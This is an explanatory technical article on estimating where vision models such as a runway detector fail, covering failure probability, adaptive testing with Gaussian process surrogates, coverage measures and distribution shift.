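# Estimating where vision models fail, and how far the estimate holds when the inputs change

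## Failure regions, coverage and distribution shift

A perception component is a trained model that turns sensor data, here camera images, into an output that the rest of a system uses. For example, a driver-assistance system needs one to find pedestrians, and an automatic landing system needs one to find the runway. All such components make mistakes on some inputs, and programmers cannot fix these one by one like bugs because no identifiable line of code produces them. A single wrong answer therefore proves little, as Wiesbrock argued in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), and only statistics from many tests can show whether a component is good enough. Those statistics depend on which inputs the tester chose, so they can predict performance in service only if the inputs there resemble the tested ones or differ in a way the tester can correct for.

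An aircraft's landing system can use a neural network to mark the outline of the runway in camera images, then work out the aircraft's position from the marks. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a network of this kind on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. They described each approach by a pair of numbers, x, made up of the glide slope angle (the angle of descent), from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The simulator generates an image for each x, and f(x) is 1 if the network misses the runway and 0 if it finds it. The failure region F is the set of all x for which f(x) = 1. On a chart of angle against distance, F is one patch or several separate patches.

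A large patch is not necessarily a large risk. Aircraft usually descend at about 3 degrees, so a patch around 6 degrees may fill a good part of the chart and contain hardly any landings. The test distribution p supplies the frequencies: it is the tester's assumption about how often each x occurs. (Some authors call it the operational or the nominal model.) Moss and colleagues assumed that the angle follows a normal curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 degrees, and they gave short distances more weight than long ones. The failure probability is the total probability that p places on the failure region:

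P(F) = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

Suppose the network misses the runway whenever the angle exceeds 4.5 degrees, and never otherwise. If the angle has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, F contains 0.13% of approaches. If the standard deviation is 0.75 degrees, F contains 2.3%, although the network and F are the same. Moss and colleagues warn that their estimate depends largely on the choice of p, and suggest learning p from recorded flights.

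### Scene parameters instead of pixels

Searching over angle and distance is more practical than searching over the images themselves. A colour image of only 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers. Almost every combination of them is noise that no camera would record, and nobody can write down how often each of the remaining images occurs in service. Every pair x of angle and distance gives a plausible view of a runway, and flight records can supply the frequencies. Because x has only two dimensions, a few hundred tests cover the space fairly well. The result is also much more useful to an engineer than a list of pixel values, since it can show, for example, that the model needs more training images of steep approaches.

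Angle and distance alone leave much of the scene unspecified. Moss and colleagues name roll angle, time of day, weather and other airports' runways as parameters that one could add. If the simulator holds these constant, F is the failure region for one runway under one set of conditions. If they vary between runs, the model can detect the runway in one run and miss it in another at the same x, so the failure region no longer has a sharp boundary. Each x instead has a failure rate r(x) between 0 and 1, and the failure probability is the average of r(x) over p. A search over scene parameters also covers only the scenes those parameters can describe, and it cannot find failures caused by small disturbances of individual pixels. Wiesbrock cites the example of a classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon after such a disturbance.

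### What random testing can establish

The simplest test campaign draws n approaches at random from p, runs them all and counts the misses. Often there are none. If the true failure probability is u, then n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of u at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

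The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.001 takes about 2,995 tests without a failure, a figure that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives for software that reads critical fields in financial documents. For a limit of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly three billion program runs without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement for the 0.001 limit from 2,995 tests to about 4,740.

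Smaller test campaigns often find no failures even when the system has some. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which concerns harmful outputs of language models but uses the same formula, gives a 73.1% chance that a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes all 313 tests in a set. The runway study used 999 simulator runs. If all of them had been random draws from p, they would have missed a failure region containing 0.1% of approaches with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.37. On average, they would have hit the region about once, which is enough to show that it exists but far too little to map its boundary.

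*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests driving planners, the software that chooses a car's path, rather than vision models. In random testing, a commercial planner had a failure rate of 0.0%, against 40.1% for a baseline planner called IDM. The commercial planner did well, but the test gave its developers nothing to repair.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate with video. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined a detector that finds cars in laser scans (LiDAR), not in camera images. Their data from the nuScenes driving dataset held 6,019 frames from 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each, in which the same cars appear repeatedly from nearly the same position. To show that the detector meets a 1%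 error limit, their test needs at least 368 independent units. There were enough frames, but only 67 recordings remained for the test after the rest were used in other steps. By the same reasoning, a hundred frames from one landing are much closer to one test than to a hundred.

### Two meanings of sequential testing

Random testing wastes effort because it ignores earlier results when choosing the next input. In adaptive testing, which engineers often call sequential testing, the tester uses each result to refit a surrogate model, a statistical model that is quick to run and predicts failure at untested inputs. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and a measure of uncertainty at every point. An acquisition rule then uses the surrogate to pick the next input, such as the point where the prediction is least certain or a point on the predicted edge of the failure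 region.

Statisticians use the same phrase for a different procedure, in which the inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution and the tester decides after each result whether to stop. *CORE-RL* (2026) proposes a procedure of this kind for certifying control policies learned by trial and error, with sampling continuing only while the early results leave certification achievable.

Choosing the inputs breaks the 3/n rule's assumption that they come from p, and choosing when to stop breaks its assumption that n was fixed in advance. Suppose the true failure probability is exactly 0.001, and a tester hopes to show that it is lower. A run of 2,995 tests without a failure will mislead her in 5% of campaigns, which is the error rate she accepted. But if she sees one failure, she continues to 4,740 tests, where a single failure would still satisfy the 95% limit. Each check has a 5% error rate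 on its own, but using both raises the overall rate to about 7.6%. A third check, at about 6,300 tests with two failures allowed, raises it above 9%. Anytime-valid tests prevent this because their error rate holds however often the tester looks.

A campaign can be sequential in both senses at once. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) tracks the estimates from several acquisition rules on a two-dimensional engineering benchmark, which involves no vision model and has a known failure probability of 0.00446. Under two of the rules, the estimate rose to about 0.0055 around the twelfth step before settling on the correct value. Stopping at the peak would have overstated the risk by nearly a quarter. The estimate rose too high because the surrogate was very uncertain about unexplored areas, which counted for a while as possible failures.

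### Importance weights

An adaptive test meets failures far more often than an aircraft in service would, so its raw failure rate does not estimate P(F). Importance weights correct the distortion. Suppose steep approaches make up 1% of landings under p, but a tester who suspects trouble there draws half of her 1,000 tests from them. The network misses the runway in 100 of the 500 steep tests and in 1 of the 500 ordinary ones, a raw failure rate of 10.1%. Now give every test the weight

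w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where q is the distribution from which she actually drew. A steep test gets 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and an ordinary test gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted estimate is (100 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98)/1,000, or about 0.4%.

The single ordinary miss counts for as much as 99 steep ones. Without it, the estimate would have been 0.2%, half as large. This is the method's usual weakness. If the tester draws few inputs from the part of the space where most landings take place, a handful of heavily weighted inputs determine the estimate.

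Importance weights divide by the probability of drawing each point under the sampling distribution q. An acquisition rule that always takes the highest-scoring point draws nothing at random, so there is no such probability to divide by. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the search from the estimate. An adaptive search first locates the dangerous region, then fresh, independent draws from a fixed and known q supply the estimate. The paper includes a braking problem but no vision model.

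### Four claims that share the name coverage

After a test campaign, the tester may claim good coverage. The claim can mean one of four things, depending on the field, and each requires different knowledge to support.

| Claim | What the number measures | What it takes to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Input coverage | How densely the tested points fill the space of scene parameters | The list of tested points |
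| Region recovery | How far the estimated failure region matches the true one | The true failure region |
| Confidence guarantee | An upper limit on P(F) that holds in, say, 95% of repeated campaigns | Random tests with known drawing probabilities, and p |
| Conformal coverage | The share of new cases whose true answer falls inside the model's prediction region | Labelled cases from the same distribution as the new ones |

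Moss and colleagues measure input coverage by laying a grid over the chart and basing the score on the average distance from each grid point to the nearest test, with each distance capped at the grid spacing. A score of 1 means that every grid point has a test on it. The calculation uses neither the test outcomes nor p. If 992 tests are spread evenly over the runway chart, at 31 angles and 32 distances, neighbouring tests are about 0.19 degrees and 0.12 nautical miles apart. A failure patch of 0.15 degrees by 0.1 nautical miles can fit between them. If that patch is close to the runway at 3 degrees, it contains about 1% of all landings under the study's p. So a test set can look thorough and still miss a serious failure. Wiesbrock makes a related distinction between complete test sets, which include every kind of situation, and representative ones, which include each kind as often as it occurs.

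Most people who look at a map of failures probably take it as a claim of region recovery. The runway paper measures this with output coverage, the share of the chart on which the surrogate and the true system agree. Computing it requires knowing where the true system fails, so the paper uses toy problems. In one of these, the failure region consists of two separate squares, and each strategy had 90 tests to find them. A strategy that only refined the edges of known failures reached 96% output coverage, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 94%. Uniform random tests on this problem fail only about 5% of the time, so a surrogate that predicted no failures anywhere would still have about 95% output coverage. Combining edge refinement with exploration and with sampling inside the predicted region raised output coverage only to 97.8%, but cut the error in the failure probability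 to 3.6%. High output coverage also doesn't require high input coverage, since the edge-refining strategy had an input coverage of just 0.056.

The third claim attaches a probability to the campaign itself. Dietrich and colleagues write it as

P(P(F) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − β,

where the outer probability runs over the random choice of tests, ε is the limit that the tester computes from them, and β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. A clean run of 2,995 random approaches gives ε = 0.001 with β = 0.05. It gives no map of F, since there were no failures to put on it. It gives poor input coverage too. Under the runway study's p only about three approaches in 100,000 are steeper than 5 degrees, so with roughly 91% probability none of the 2,995 tests falls in the upper third of the angle range. The guarantee is sound all the same, because p puts so little weight there. Conversely, a tester with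 an excellent map from an adaptive search has no guarantee until somebody adds random draws or some other argument that bounds the map's errors.

A model's conformal coverage and its failure probability do not determine each other. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer, such as one position for the runway, with a set of answers wide enough to contain the truth in, say, 90% of new cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains that this guarantee holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model gets large sets. A network that puts the runway in the wrong place on every approach can therefore have valid 90% coverage. A low failure probability also does not determine the coverage of any prediction set, since f(x) records only whether the network's single answer passed the test.

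The 90% is also an average over the population. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population, where the sets contain the truth for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Average coverage is still 90%. If ordinary approaches are the first group and steep ones the second, the whole failure region can fall within the 10% of misses that the guarantee allows. The 90% is also averaged over possible draws of the calibration data, the labelled cases that set the width of the sets. With 1,000 of these cases, the coverage a user gets typically lies between 88% and 92%.

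### Three ways in which the inputs can change

The deployment distribution is how often the component receives each input in use. It can differ from the test distribution in three ways, which weaken the four claims to different degrees.

In a frequency shift, the same scenes occur in different proportions, and the failure region stays where it was. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. With the actual proportions in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Neither tester made a mistake, and either could have got the right figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by those proportions. The effect can be much larger in the runway case, where the region above 4.5 degrees held 0.13% of landings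 when the average angle was 3 degrees, but holds 16% at an airport where the average is 4.

Frequency shift leaves input coverage and a map of the failure region intact. A confidence guarantee or a conformal guarantee has to be recomputed with importance weights, which requires knowing the new frequencies. Weighting reduces precision. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model for reading brain and body scans whose calibration data were half infants and half adults, while the hospital sees 5% infants and 95% adults. The weights are 0.1 for infants and 1.9 for adults. By the standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares), 1,000 calibration scans then give about as much precision as 550 unweighted ones. Patel and Jung point out that an error limit that holds separately in clear weather and in rain holds for every mixture of the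 two, as long as conditions within each kind of weather stay the same. This avoids the need for weights but requires enough data for each kind of weather, which their recordings lacked.

A support shift occurs when inputs fall outside the tested range, such as approaches at 8 degrees when the tests ended at 7, or night landings when every test took place by day. Weighting cannot correct for this, because the test had zero probability of drawing such an input, and that probability is the weight's denominator. The surrogate model will still produce a prediction at 8 degrees, but it is an extrapolation that no test has checked. All four claims were about the old range, so learning about the new range requires tests there.

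In an appearance shift, the scene parameters stay the same but the images change. The view from an aircraft at 3 degrees and 1 mile looks different in X-Plane than through a real camera over a real runway. The network may succeed on one image and fail on the other, so the failure region can move. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of such differences in the testing of automated cars. According to the review, a simulator that is easier than reality hides real failures and creates false confidence, while one with faults of its own raises false alarms, so engineers investigate failures that no real car would have. How a given visual difference changes a test's outcome is mostly unknown. Only 61 of the studies reported measurements in more than one of four categories (sensor images, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics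 and safety outcomes), and the reviewers caution that even this does not establish cause and effect.

Shifts in real data rarely occur one at a time. When Patel and Jung applied a rejection threshold chosen in clear weather to recordings made in rain, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17% per frame. Rain alters the laser returns, which is a kind of appearance shift, but the rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so the mix of scenes also changed. There were too few separate recordings to confirm the rise at the stated error rate.

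Appearance shift causes a particular confusion, because researchers who work with images tend to file it under covariate shift. That term means that the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between input and correct answer stays fixed. One of the examples in Angelopoulos and Bates is a model that outlines objects in photographs, calibrated on morning images and used in the afternoon, when the light is different. For the model, whose input is the photograph, this is a covariate shift. For a tester who describes scenes by their parameters it need not be one, and a little notation shows why. Let m(z) = 1 if the network misses the runway in image z, and let g(z | x) be the frequency with which scene x produces image z. The failure rate at x is then

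r(x) = ∫ m(z) g(z | x) dz

If a real camera replaces the simulator, m stays the same because the network does, and p stays the same because the landings do. Only g changes, to some g′. In pixel space, this is a covariate shift, because the only change is in how often each image occurs. In parameter space, the input distribution is the same but the failure function r has changed.

Whether weighting can work depends on how the inputs are described. In parameter space, p is the same before and after the shift, so every weight equals 1 and the weighted estimate repeats the old error exactly. In pixel space, the right weights exist in principle, but finding them requires knowing how probable each real photograph is under the simulator. That probability is zero for a photograph with lens flare or worn paint that the simulator never draws, so the covariate shift is also a support shift. Moss and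 colleagues suggest a more direct remedy for the runway detector, which is to fly a representative set of the simulated approaches and compare the network's outputs. They restrict this to approaches that are safe to fly, so the most dangerous part of the chart can be tested only in simulation.

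## A runway detector tested in a flight simulator

Moss and colleagues designed their method, Bayesian Safety Validation, for systems whose tests return only a yes or a no. Many earlier methods for estimating rare failures need a number that shows how close each run came to failing, which they use to search for failures. The runway network only finds the runway or misses it, and a success at 4 degrees doesn't show whether it would also succeed at 4.1 degrees. The method makes up for the missing number with a surrogate model. One test campaign should then produce some failures, the failure most likely to occur in service, and an estimate of the failure probability P(F). Xwing, a company working on autonomous cargo aircraft, funded the study. The 2023 paper describes the method as a supplement to the certification of one such aircraft by the US Federal Aviation Administration, alongside the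 standard procedures for ordinary software.

### A surrogate for yes-or-no results

A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown function at any set of points as jointly normal. A kernel sets how strongly the values at two points x and x′ are correlated. Moss and colleagues use

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′| / ℓ)

with both the length scale ℓ and the standard deviation s fixed at about 0.9. The correlation is 37% at a distance of ℓ and 5% at 3ℓ.

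A Gaussian process can predict any number, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore works with logits. The logit of a probability u is log(u/(1 − u)), which is 0 at u = 0.5 and grows without limit towards either end. Because the logits of exactly 0 and 1 are infinite, the method first moves the results slightly inwards, to ε and 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, a missed runway becomes +4.6 and a detected one −4.6. The Gaussian process fits these numbers, and the logistic function turns its prediction z(x) back into a failure probability:

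f̂(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(x)))

(The paper also includes a setting for the steepness of this curve and a small correction for ε.)

Before any test, z is 0 and the predicted failure probability f̂ is 0.5 everywhere. If the detector misses the runway in the first test, z is 1.7 at a distance of ℓ from that test, and f̂ is about 0.84. At 3ℓ, f̂ is still 0.56, so the surrogate predicts failure over the whole chart, though f̂ is barely above 0.5 in the far corners. If the detector finds the runway in a second test, the predicted boundary is the line halfway between the two tests. With hundreds of tests, the surrogate predicts roughly the same result at each untested point as at the nearest tested points.

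The Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation σ̂(x), which is small near tests and large in the gaps between them. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) point out in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* that it depends only on where the tests are, not on their results.

### Three rules for choosing the next test

Each round of the campaign picks three tests, one by each of three acquisition rules. Uncertainty exploration looks for gaps and takes the point with the highest value of

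σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/(αt)),

where t is the number of the round and α is a constant. The second factor favours likely scenes at first and fades later. Under the study's p, an approach at 5 degrees is about 3,000 times less likely than one at 3 degrees. If α = 1, the factor reduces its score to 0.0003 of the original in round 1, to 0.45 in round 10 and to 0.92 in round 100.

Boundary refinement looks for the edge of the failure region. It takes the point with the highest value of

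[f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + λσ̂(x)] · p(x)^(1/(αt)), with λ = 0.1.

The product f̂(1 − f̂) is largest where the surrogate gives even odds of a miss.

Failure region sampling draws a point at random instead of taking a maximum. It adds a small margin to the prediction, ĥ(x) = f̂(x) + λσ̂(x), and keeps only points where ĥ(x) is at least 0.5. It draws from these with probability proportional to ĥ(x)p(x), so most of its tests are failures that are likely to occur in service. If no point reaches 0.5, it draws with probability proportional to ĥ(x) alone.

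To work through one round by hand, suppose that round 30 has α = 1 and only four candidate scenes, all at the same distance from the runway. Earlier tests found misses around 3.5 degrees and successes on either side, but no test has been run near 6 degrees. The predictions f̂ and σ̂ below are invented for the example, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Glide slope | f̂ | σ̂ | Likelihood relative to 3° | Exploration score | Boundary score | Chance in the random draw |
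|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0° | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 3.5° | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 4.0° | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 6.0° | 0.45 | 0.9 | almost 0 | 0.49 | 0.19 | almost 0 |

Exploration selects 6 degrees, boundary refinement selects 4 degrees, and the random draw will probably select 3.5 degrees. The simulator renders the three scenes, the network processes them, and the surrogate is refitted to all 90 results so far. With the same predictions in round 10, exploration would have selected 4 degrees, because p would have reduced the score of the 6-degree scene to 0.15.

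### The runway campaign

Only missed runways counted as failures in the campaign, so the network's false alarms did not affect the result. After 333 rounds, or 999 simulator runs, the network had missed the runway 571 times. The misses formed several separate patches on the chart.

To get from the map to a failure probability, Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the chart. They set ĝ(x) = 1 wherever the final surrogate puts the failure probability at 0.5 or more, and 0 elsewhere. The estimate is the share of p that falls on predicted failures:

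P̂ = Σ p(xᵢ) ĝ(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

The resulting probability of a miss was 0.0058 for a single image, taken at one angle and one distance. An aircraft on approach passes through the whole range of distances, so the chance of at least one miss during a landing may be higher.

If the true failure probability is near 0.0058, 999 random draws from p would have produced about 6 misses. That would be too few for a useful map of the network's failures, and the adaptive campaign clearly showed the engineers more about where they occur. But random draws would have given a confidence interval, which the surrogate's estimate of 0.0058 lacks. For 6 misses in 999 independent tests, the 95% interval is about 0.002 to 0.013.

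### Coverage and accuracy

The campaign's input coverage was 0.681. The formula is

C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(dⱼ, δ)/δ,

where the sum runs over n grid points with spacing δ, and dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. To judge the number, it helps to compare it with the paper's three toy problems, on which Moss and colleagues ran several methods with 999 tests each. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads tests evenly over the range of each parameter, scored 0.682 on all three. A score of 0.681 therefore means that the runway tests filled the chart about as well as an ordinary spread of points chosen in advance.

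Higher coverage did not reliably mean a better estimate. On a toy problem with a failure region shaped like the runway detector's, a regular grid had the highest coverage of any method (0.774) but the worst estimate, which was off by 58%. The adaptive method had the lowest coverage (0.638), but its estimate was off by 0.7%. On another problem with three smooth failure regions, the regular grid's estimate was off by only 0.3%.

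Moss and colleagues ran every combination of the three rules on the problem with two square failure regions, repeating each 90-test campaign with five random seeds. Comparing the combinations shows what each rule contributes.

| Rules in use | Tests that failed | Input coverage | Relative error of P̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 0.233 | 0.044 |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 0.056 | 0.937 |
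| Failure region sampling | 71% | 0.066 | 0.217 |
| Exploration and boundary | 19% | 0.159 | 0.185 |
| Boundary and failure sampling | 44% | 0.087 | 0.248 |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 0.163 | 0.101 |
| All three | 30% | 0.138 | 0.036 |

Boundary refinement probably does so badly alone because one square is much less likely than the other under p, and a rule that only follows known edges can spend its tests on the less likely one. Some exploration is clearly necessary, but beyond that, coverage is a poor guide to the error. Exploration with boundary refinement covers more of the space than all three rules together, yet its error is five times as large.

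The table gives weaker support for the claim that all three rules are needed. Exploration alone had an error of 0.044, against 0.036 for the full method. That is a small difference for five seeds, and the paper gives no spread for these figures. Exploration also doesn't use the test results, since σ̂ depends only on where the tests are. So a test plan fixed in advance and weighted towards likely scenes might have given almost as good a probability estimate on this problem. The other two rules do find many more failures, which is useful to engineers who want examples to fix.

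### An estimate computed from the surrogate

The paper presents the grid formula as a form of importance sampling and describes importance sampling as unbiased. That is true of a weighted average of real test results. The grid formula averages ĝ, the surrogate's predictions, so it gives the failure probability of the surrogate. Apart from the small error due to the grid, the difference from the truth is

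P̂ − P(F) = p(false alarms) − p(missed failures).

False alarms here are scenes where the surrogate predicts a miss but the network finds the runway, and missed failures are the reverse. These errors can cancel out, so a map with both may still give a good estimate by luck.

Moss and colleagues report that the runway estimate settled after just over 400 runs, which shows that further tests no longer changed the surrogate much. The estimate would have settled the same way even if the tests had missed a region of failures. If that region held 1% of the probability under p, the true failure probability would be nearly 1.6%, almost three times the estimate. The tests were densest around 3 degrees, which makes so large an omission less likely, but the result sets no upper limit on how much probability they missed.

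A simple way to obtain such a limit is to draw new scenes at random from p and compare the network's results with the surrogate's predictions. If 515 draws produced no disagreement, we could say with 95% confidence that the two disagree on at most 0.58% of scenes, which would put P(F) at no more than about 1.2%. About three of the draws should be misses that the surrogate predicts correctly, and these are not disagreements. The check would require half as much simulation as the whole campaign, and the true P(F) could still be twice the estimate.

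Moss and colleagues use another formula for systems that can give different results on the same input. It weights the real outcomes and comes with a 99% interval. They tried it on a toy decision problem with a failure rate of about 0.04% in random runs. The adaptive search found failures in about 9% of its runs and gave a stable estimate. However, the interval relies on a large-sample approximation, and the rules that generate the tests change every round. A limit valid at a stated confidence requires a stricter design, such as the one used for the braking system in the next section.

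Later work has tried to repair the estimate in two ways. Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, warn that a surrogate's bias carries over to any estimate computed from its predictions. In their example, a Gaussian process fitted to 50 tests approximated a function with four failure regions fairly well but misclassified points near the boundaries, where a small error can change the result. Their method searches for the boundary until the estimate stops improving. It then draws a large sample from p and spends the remaining simulator runs on the points with the least certain predictions. The final estimate uses simulator results for those points and predictions for the rest. This corrects mistakes along known boundaries, but not in regions where the surrogate's wrong predictions have low uncertainty, because the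 method never runs a test there.

In that paper the two researchers rejected importance sampling as too variable when only a few hundred runs are available. Two years later they came back to it. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, start from the ideal sampling distribution,

q*(x) = f(x) p(x) / P(F),

which is p restricted to the failure region. Every draw from q* is a failure with weight p/q* = P(F), so a single test would give the exact answer. Nobody can draw from q* without already knowing the answer, but a surrogate can approximate it. The third rule in the runway study does this too, although the runway estimate then makes no direct use of the outcomes. Renganathan and Booth use each real result twice, to improve the surrogate and as a weighted term in the estimate. They also mix some of p into the sampling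 distribution so that the search eventually reaches every part of the space. They prove that the estimate converges to P(F) as the number of tests grows. That is a statement about the long run, and it doesn't supply an upper limit after 999 tests. Both of their methods also expect the simulator to return a number that can be compared with a threshold, so the runway detector would first need a score for how well it found the runway.

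### What level set estimation guarantees

Theory on level set estimation does give guarantees for a map. The task is to decide, for every point, whether an unknown function g lies above or below a threshold h. If g is a failure score, the points above h are the failure region. Gotovos and colleagues (2013) published the standard algorithm in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*. It keeps an interval for g at every point, equal to the Gaussian process's prediction plus or minus √βₜ standard deviations, and narrows the interval as results come in. It classifies a point as a failure once the interval lies above h, and as safe once the interval lies below h, with a tolerance ε in both cases. To choose the next test, it compares how far each undecided point's interval extends above and below h, and picks the point where the shorter of the two sides is longest. It stops when no undecided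 points remain.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any point on the wrong side of the map has a true score within ε of the threshold. To achieve this, the intervals have to be wide:

βₜ = 2 log(|D| π² t² / (6δ)),

where |D| is the number of points to classify. For the 250,000 grid points of the runway chart and δ = 0.05, √βₜ is 5.6 at the first test and 7.7 at the 999th. An older rule of thumb called the straddle uses 1.96 throughout and has no such proof behind it. Precision is also expensive. With two parameters and a common smooth kernel, halving ε takes more than four times as many tests in the worst case that the theorem allows for.

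When the guarantee holds, the map contains every grid point whose score exceeds h + ε, so the share of p on the mapped region is an upper limit on the probability of these clear failures. The guarantee does not directly limit P(F), because the map may miss failures within ε of the threshold. The effect depends on how steeply the score rises at the boundary. If the score stays close to h over half the chart, half the chart could be misclassified. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (2026) still defines accuracy point by point in this way.

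The assumptions are a bigger obstacle. Gotovos and colleagues call the task "a hopeless endeavor" if nothing is known about the function and only a few samples are available. Their theorem assumes a finite set of points, normally distributed measurement noise, and a function drawn at random from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. The kernel determines how quickly the function can change between tests. If the real function changes faster, the intervals are too narrow and the algorithm can misclassify a point, which it then never reconsiders.

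The runway detector does not meet the theorem's central assumption. Its result jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region, and its logits jump there too. Random draws from the kernel that Moss and colleagues use are jagged but have no jumps, so the theorem would not apply to their map even with much wider intervals. Betti and colleagues point out that a function that jumps from 0 to 1 never takes the value 0.5, so it has no level set to find even though the boundary is clear. They also note that smooth kernels blur the jump and may put it in the wrong place. They replace the Gaussian process with a support vector machine, a classifier that directly fits a surface between the two kinds of result. In their experiments this often took fewer simulator runs.

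Other researchers have relaxed the assumption about the kernel. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) prove that their algorithm keeps exploring in the long run even if the kernel is wrong, and *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (2021) requires only that functions of the kernel's type approximate the real function well. The 2025 paper *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* adds a rule for when to stop, but keeps the Gaussian process. Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation*, don't need a known kernel, but assume that the function is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit to how steeply it can change. They also assume that the region where the function is within *a* of the threshold shrinks at least in proportion to *a*, which rules out the flat scores that would make point-by-point accuracy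 nearly worthless.

A yes-or-no result isn't Lipschitz either. When conditions such as weather vary between runs, the failure rate r(x) replaces that result, and r(x) may change gradually across the chart. The tester could then map the region where r(x) exceeds, say, 1%. Croci and colleagues allow for function values estimated from repeated runs, so their theory could cover this case. However, measuring a failure rate of 1% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 400 runs at a single point, and the runway study had 999 runs for the whole chart.

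### Combinations of conditions

The grid that Moss and colleagues use would become impractically large with many more scene parameters. Six parameters with 500 values each would give 1.6 × 10¹⁶ grid points. Software testers use a measure of input coverage called t-way combination coverage, which is more practical when there are many parameters. The tester divides each parameter into a few levels, then takes the parameters t at a time and calculates the share of all possible combinations of levels that occur in at least one test.

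Suppose a scene is described by time of day (day or night), weather (clear, rain or fog), distance (near, middle or far) and number of runways (one or several). For t = 2 there are 37 possible pairs of conditions, such as night with fog or rain with a distant runway. A test set of only clear daylight images, with all distances and both runway options, covers 17 of them, or 46%. Adding clear nights and rainy and foggy days can raise this to 35. The tests then include every individual condition, and the only missing pairs are night with rain and night with fog.

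The number of tests grows slowly with the number of parameters because each test covers many pairs. Six parameters with ten levels each have a million full combinations but only 1,500 pairs, and one test covers 15 of those. Covering all the pairs takes at least 100 tests, and good test plans do not need vastly more. Pairwise coverage is useful if failures come from one condition or from two acting together. A test set with perfect pairwise coverage can still miss a failure that requires three conditions, or a small region of failures within a single level.

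The same count can compare a test set with deployment data. The tester lists all pairs that occur in deployment and calculates what share of them never occurred in testing. If the aircraft starts flying to an airport with rainy nights, the comparison will show a gap in the test set above, even though it covered rain and night separately. This is an easy way to detect a support shift, provided that the scene description includes the condition that changed. It does not detect a frequency shift, because a pair counts the same whether it occurs once or on every second flight. It also misses an appearance shift, which leaves the labels unchanged.

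### The operating domain and the source of the images

Moss and colleagues note that the choice of p affects the most likely failure as well as the failure probability. Both also depend on how well X-Plane matches reality. Later work on runway detection has defined the operating conditions more precisely and produced some evidence on how well simulated images can substitute for real ones.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents a public set of about 110,000 synthetic runway images and a written operating domain, the set of conditions under which the detector has to work. The aircraft must be between 280 and 6,000 metres from the runway threshold, within 3 degrees of the centreline, and on a vertical path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. The domain also limits pitch, roll and yaw, and the roll limit tightens from 30 degrees to 10 as the aircraft gets closer. The first version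 of the dataset allowed some unrealistic approaches.

Such limits can matter as much as the shape of p, so a failure probability is hard to interpret unless the domain is stated with it. About 0.8% of the runway study's p lies below 1.8 degrees, outside the LARD domain, if we ignore small differences in how the two studies measure angles. That is more than the whole estimated failure probability of 0.58%. If the misses were concentrated at these shallow angles, excluding them from the domain could reduce the estimate almost to zero.

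An operating domain does not specify p, though. For each runway, Bougacha and colleagues draw ten positions from each of three distance bands, uniformly within the limits. Real aircraft are far more often near the middle of the range than at its edges. A detector's score on LARD 2.0 is therefore an average over the domain, and converting it to an average over landings would take importance weights. The LARD 2.0 software can also draw from normal distributions or use recorded flight paths, which would be closer to what Moss and colleagues recommend. The dataset contains only clear daylight scenes, because some image sources can't produce night or bad weather, so it covers the same 17 of 37 pairs as the first test set above. The researchers also left out airports with poor satellite images.

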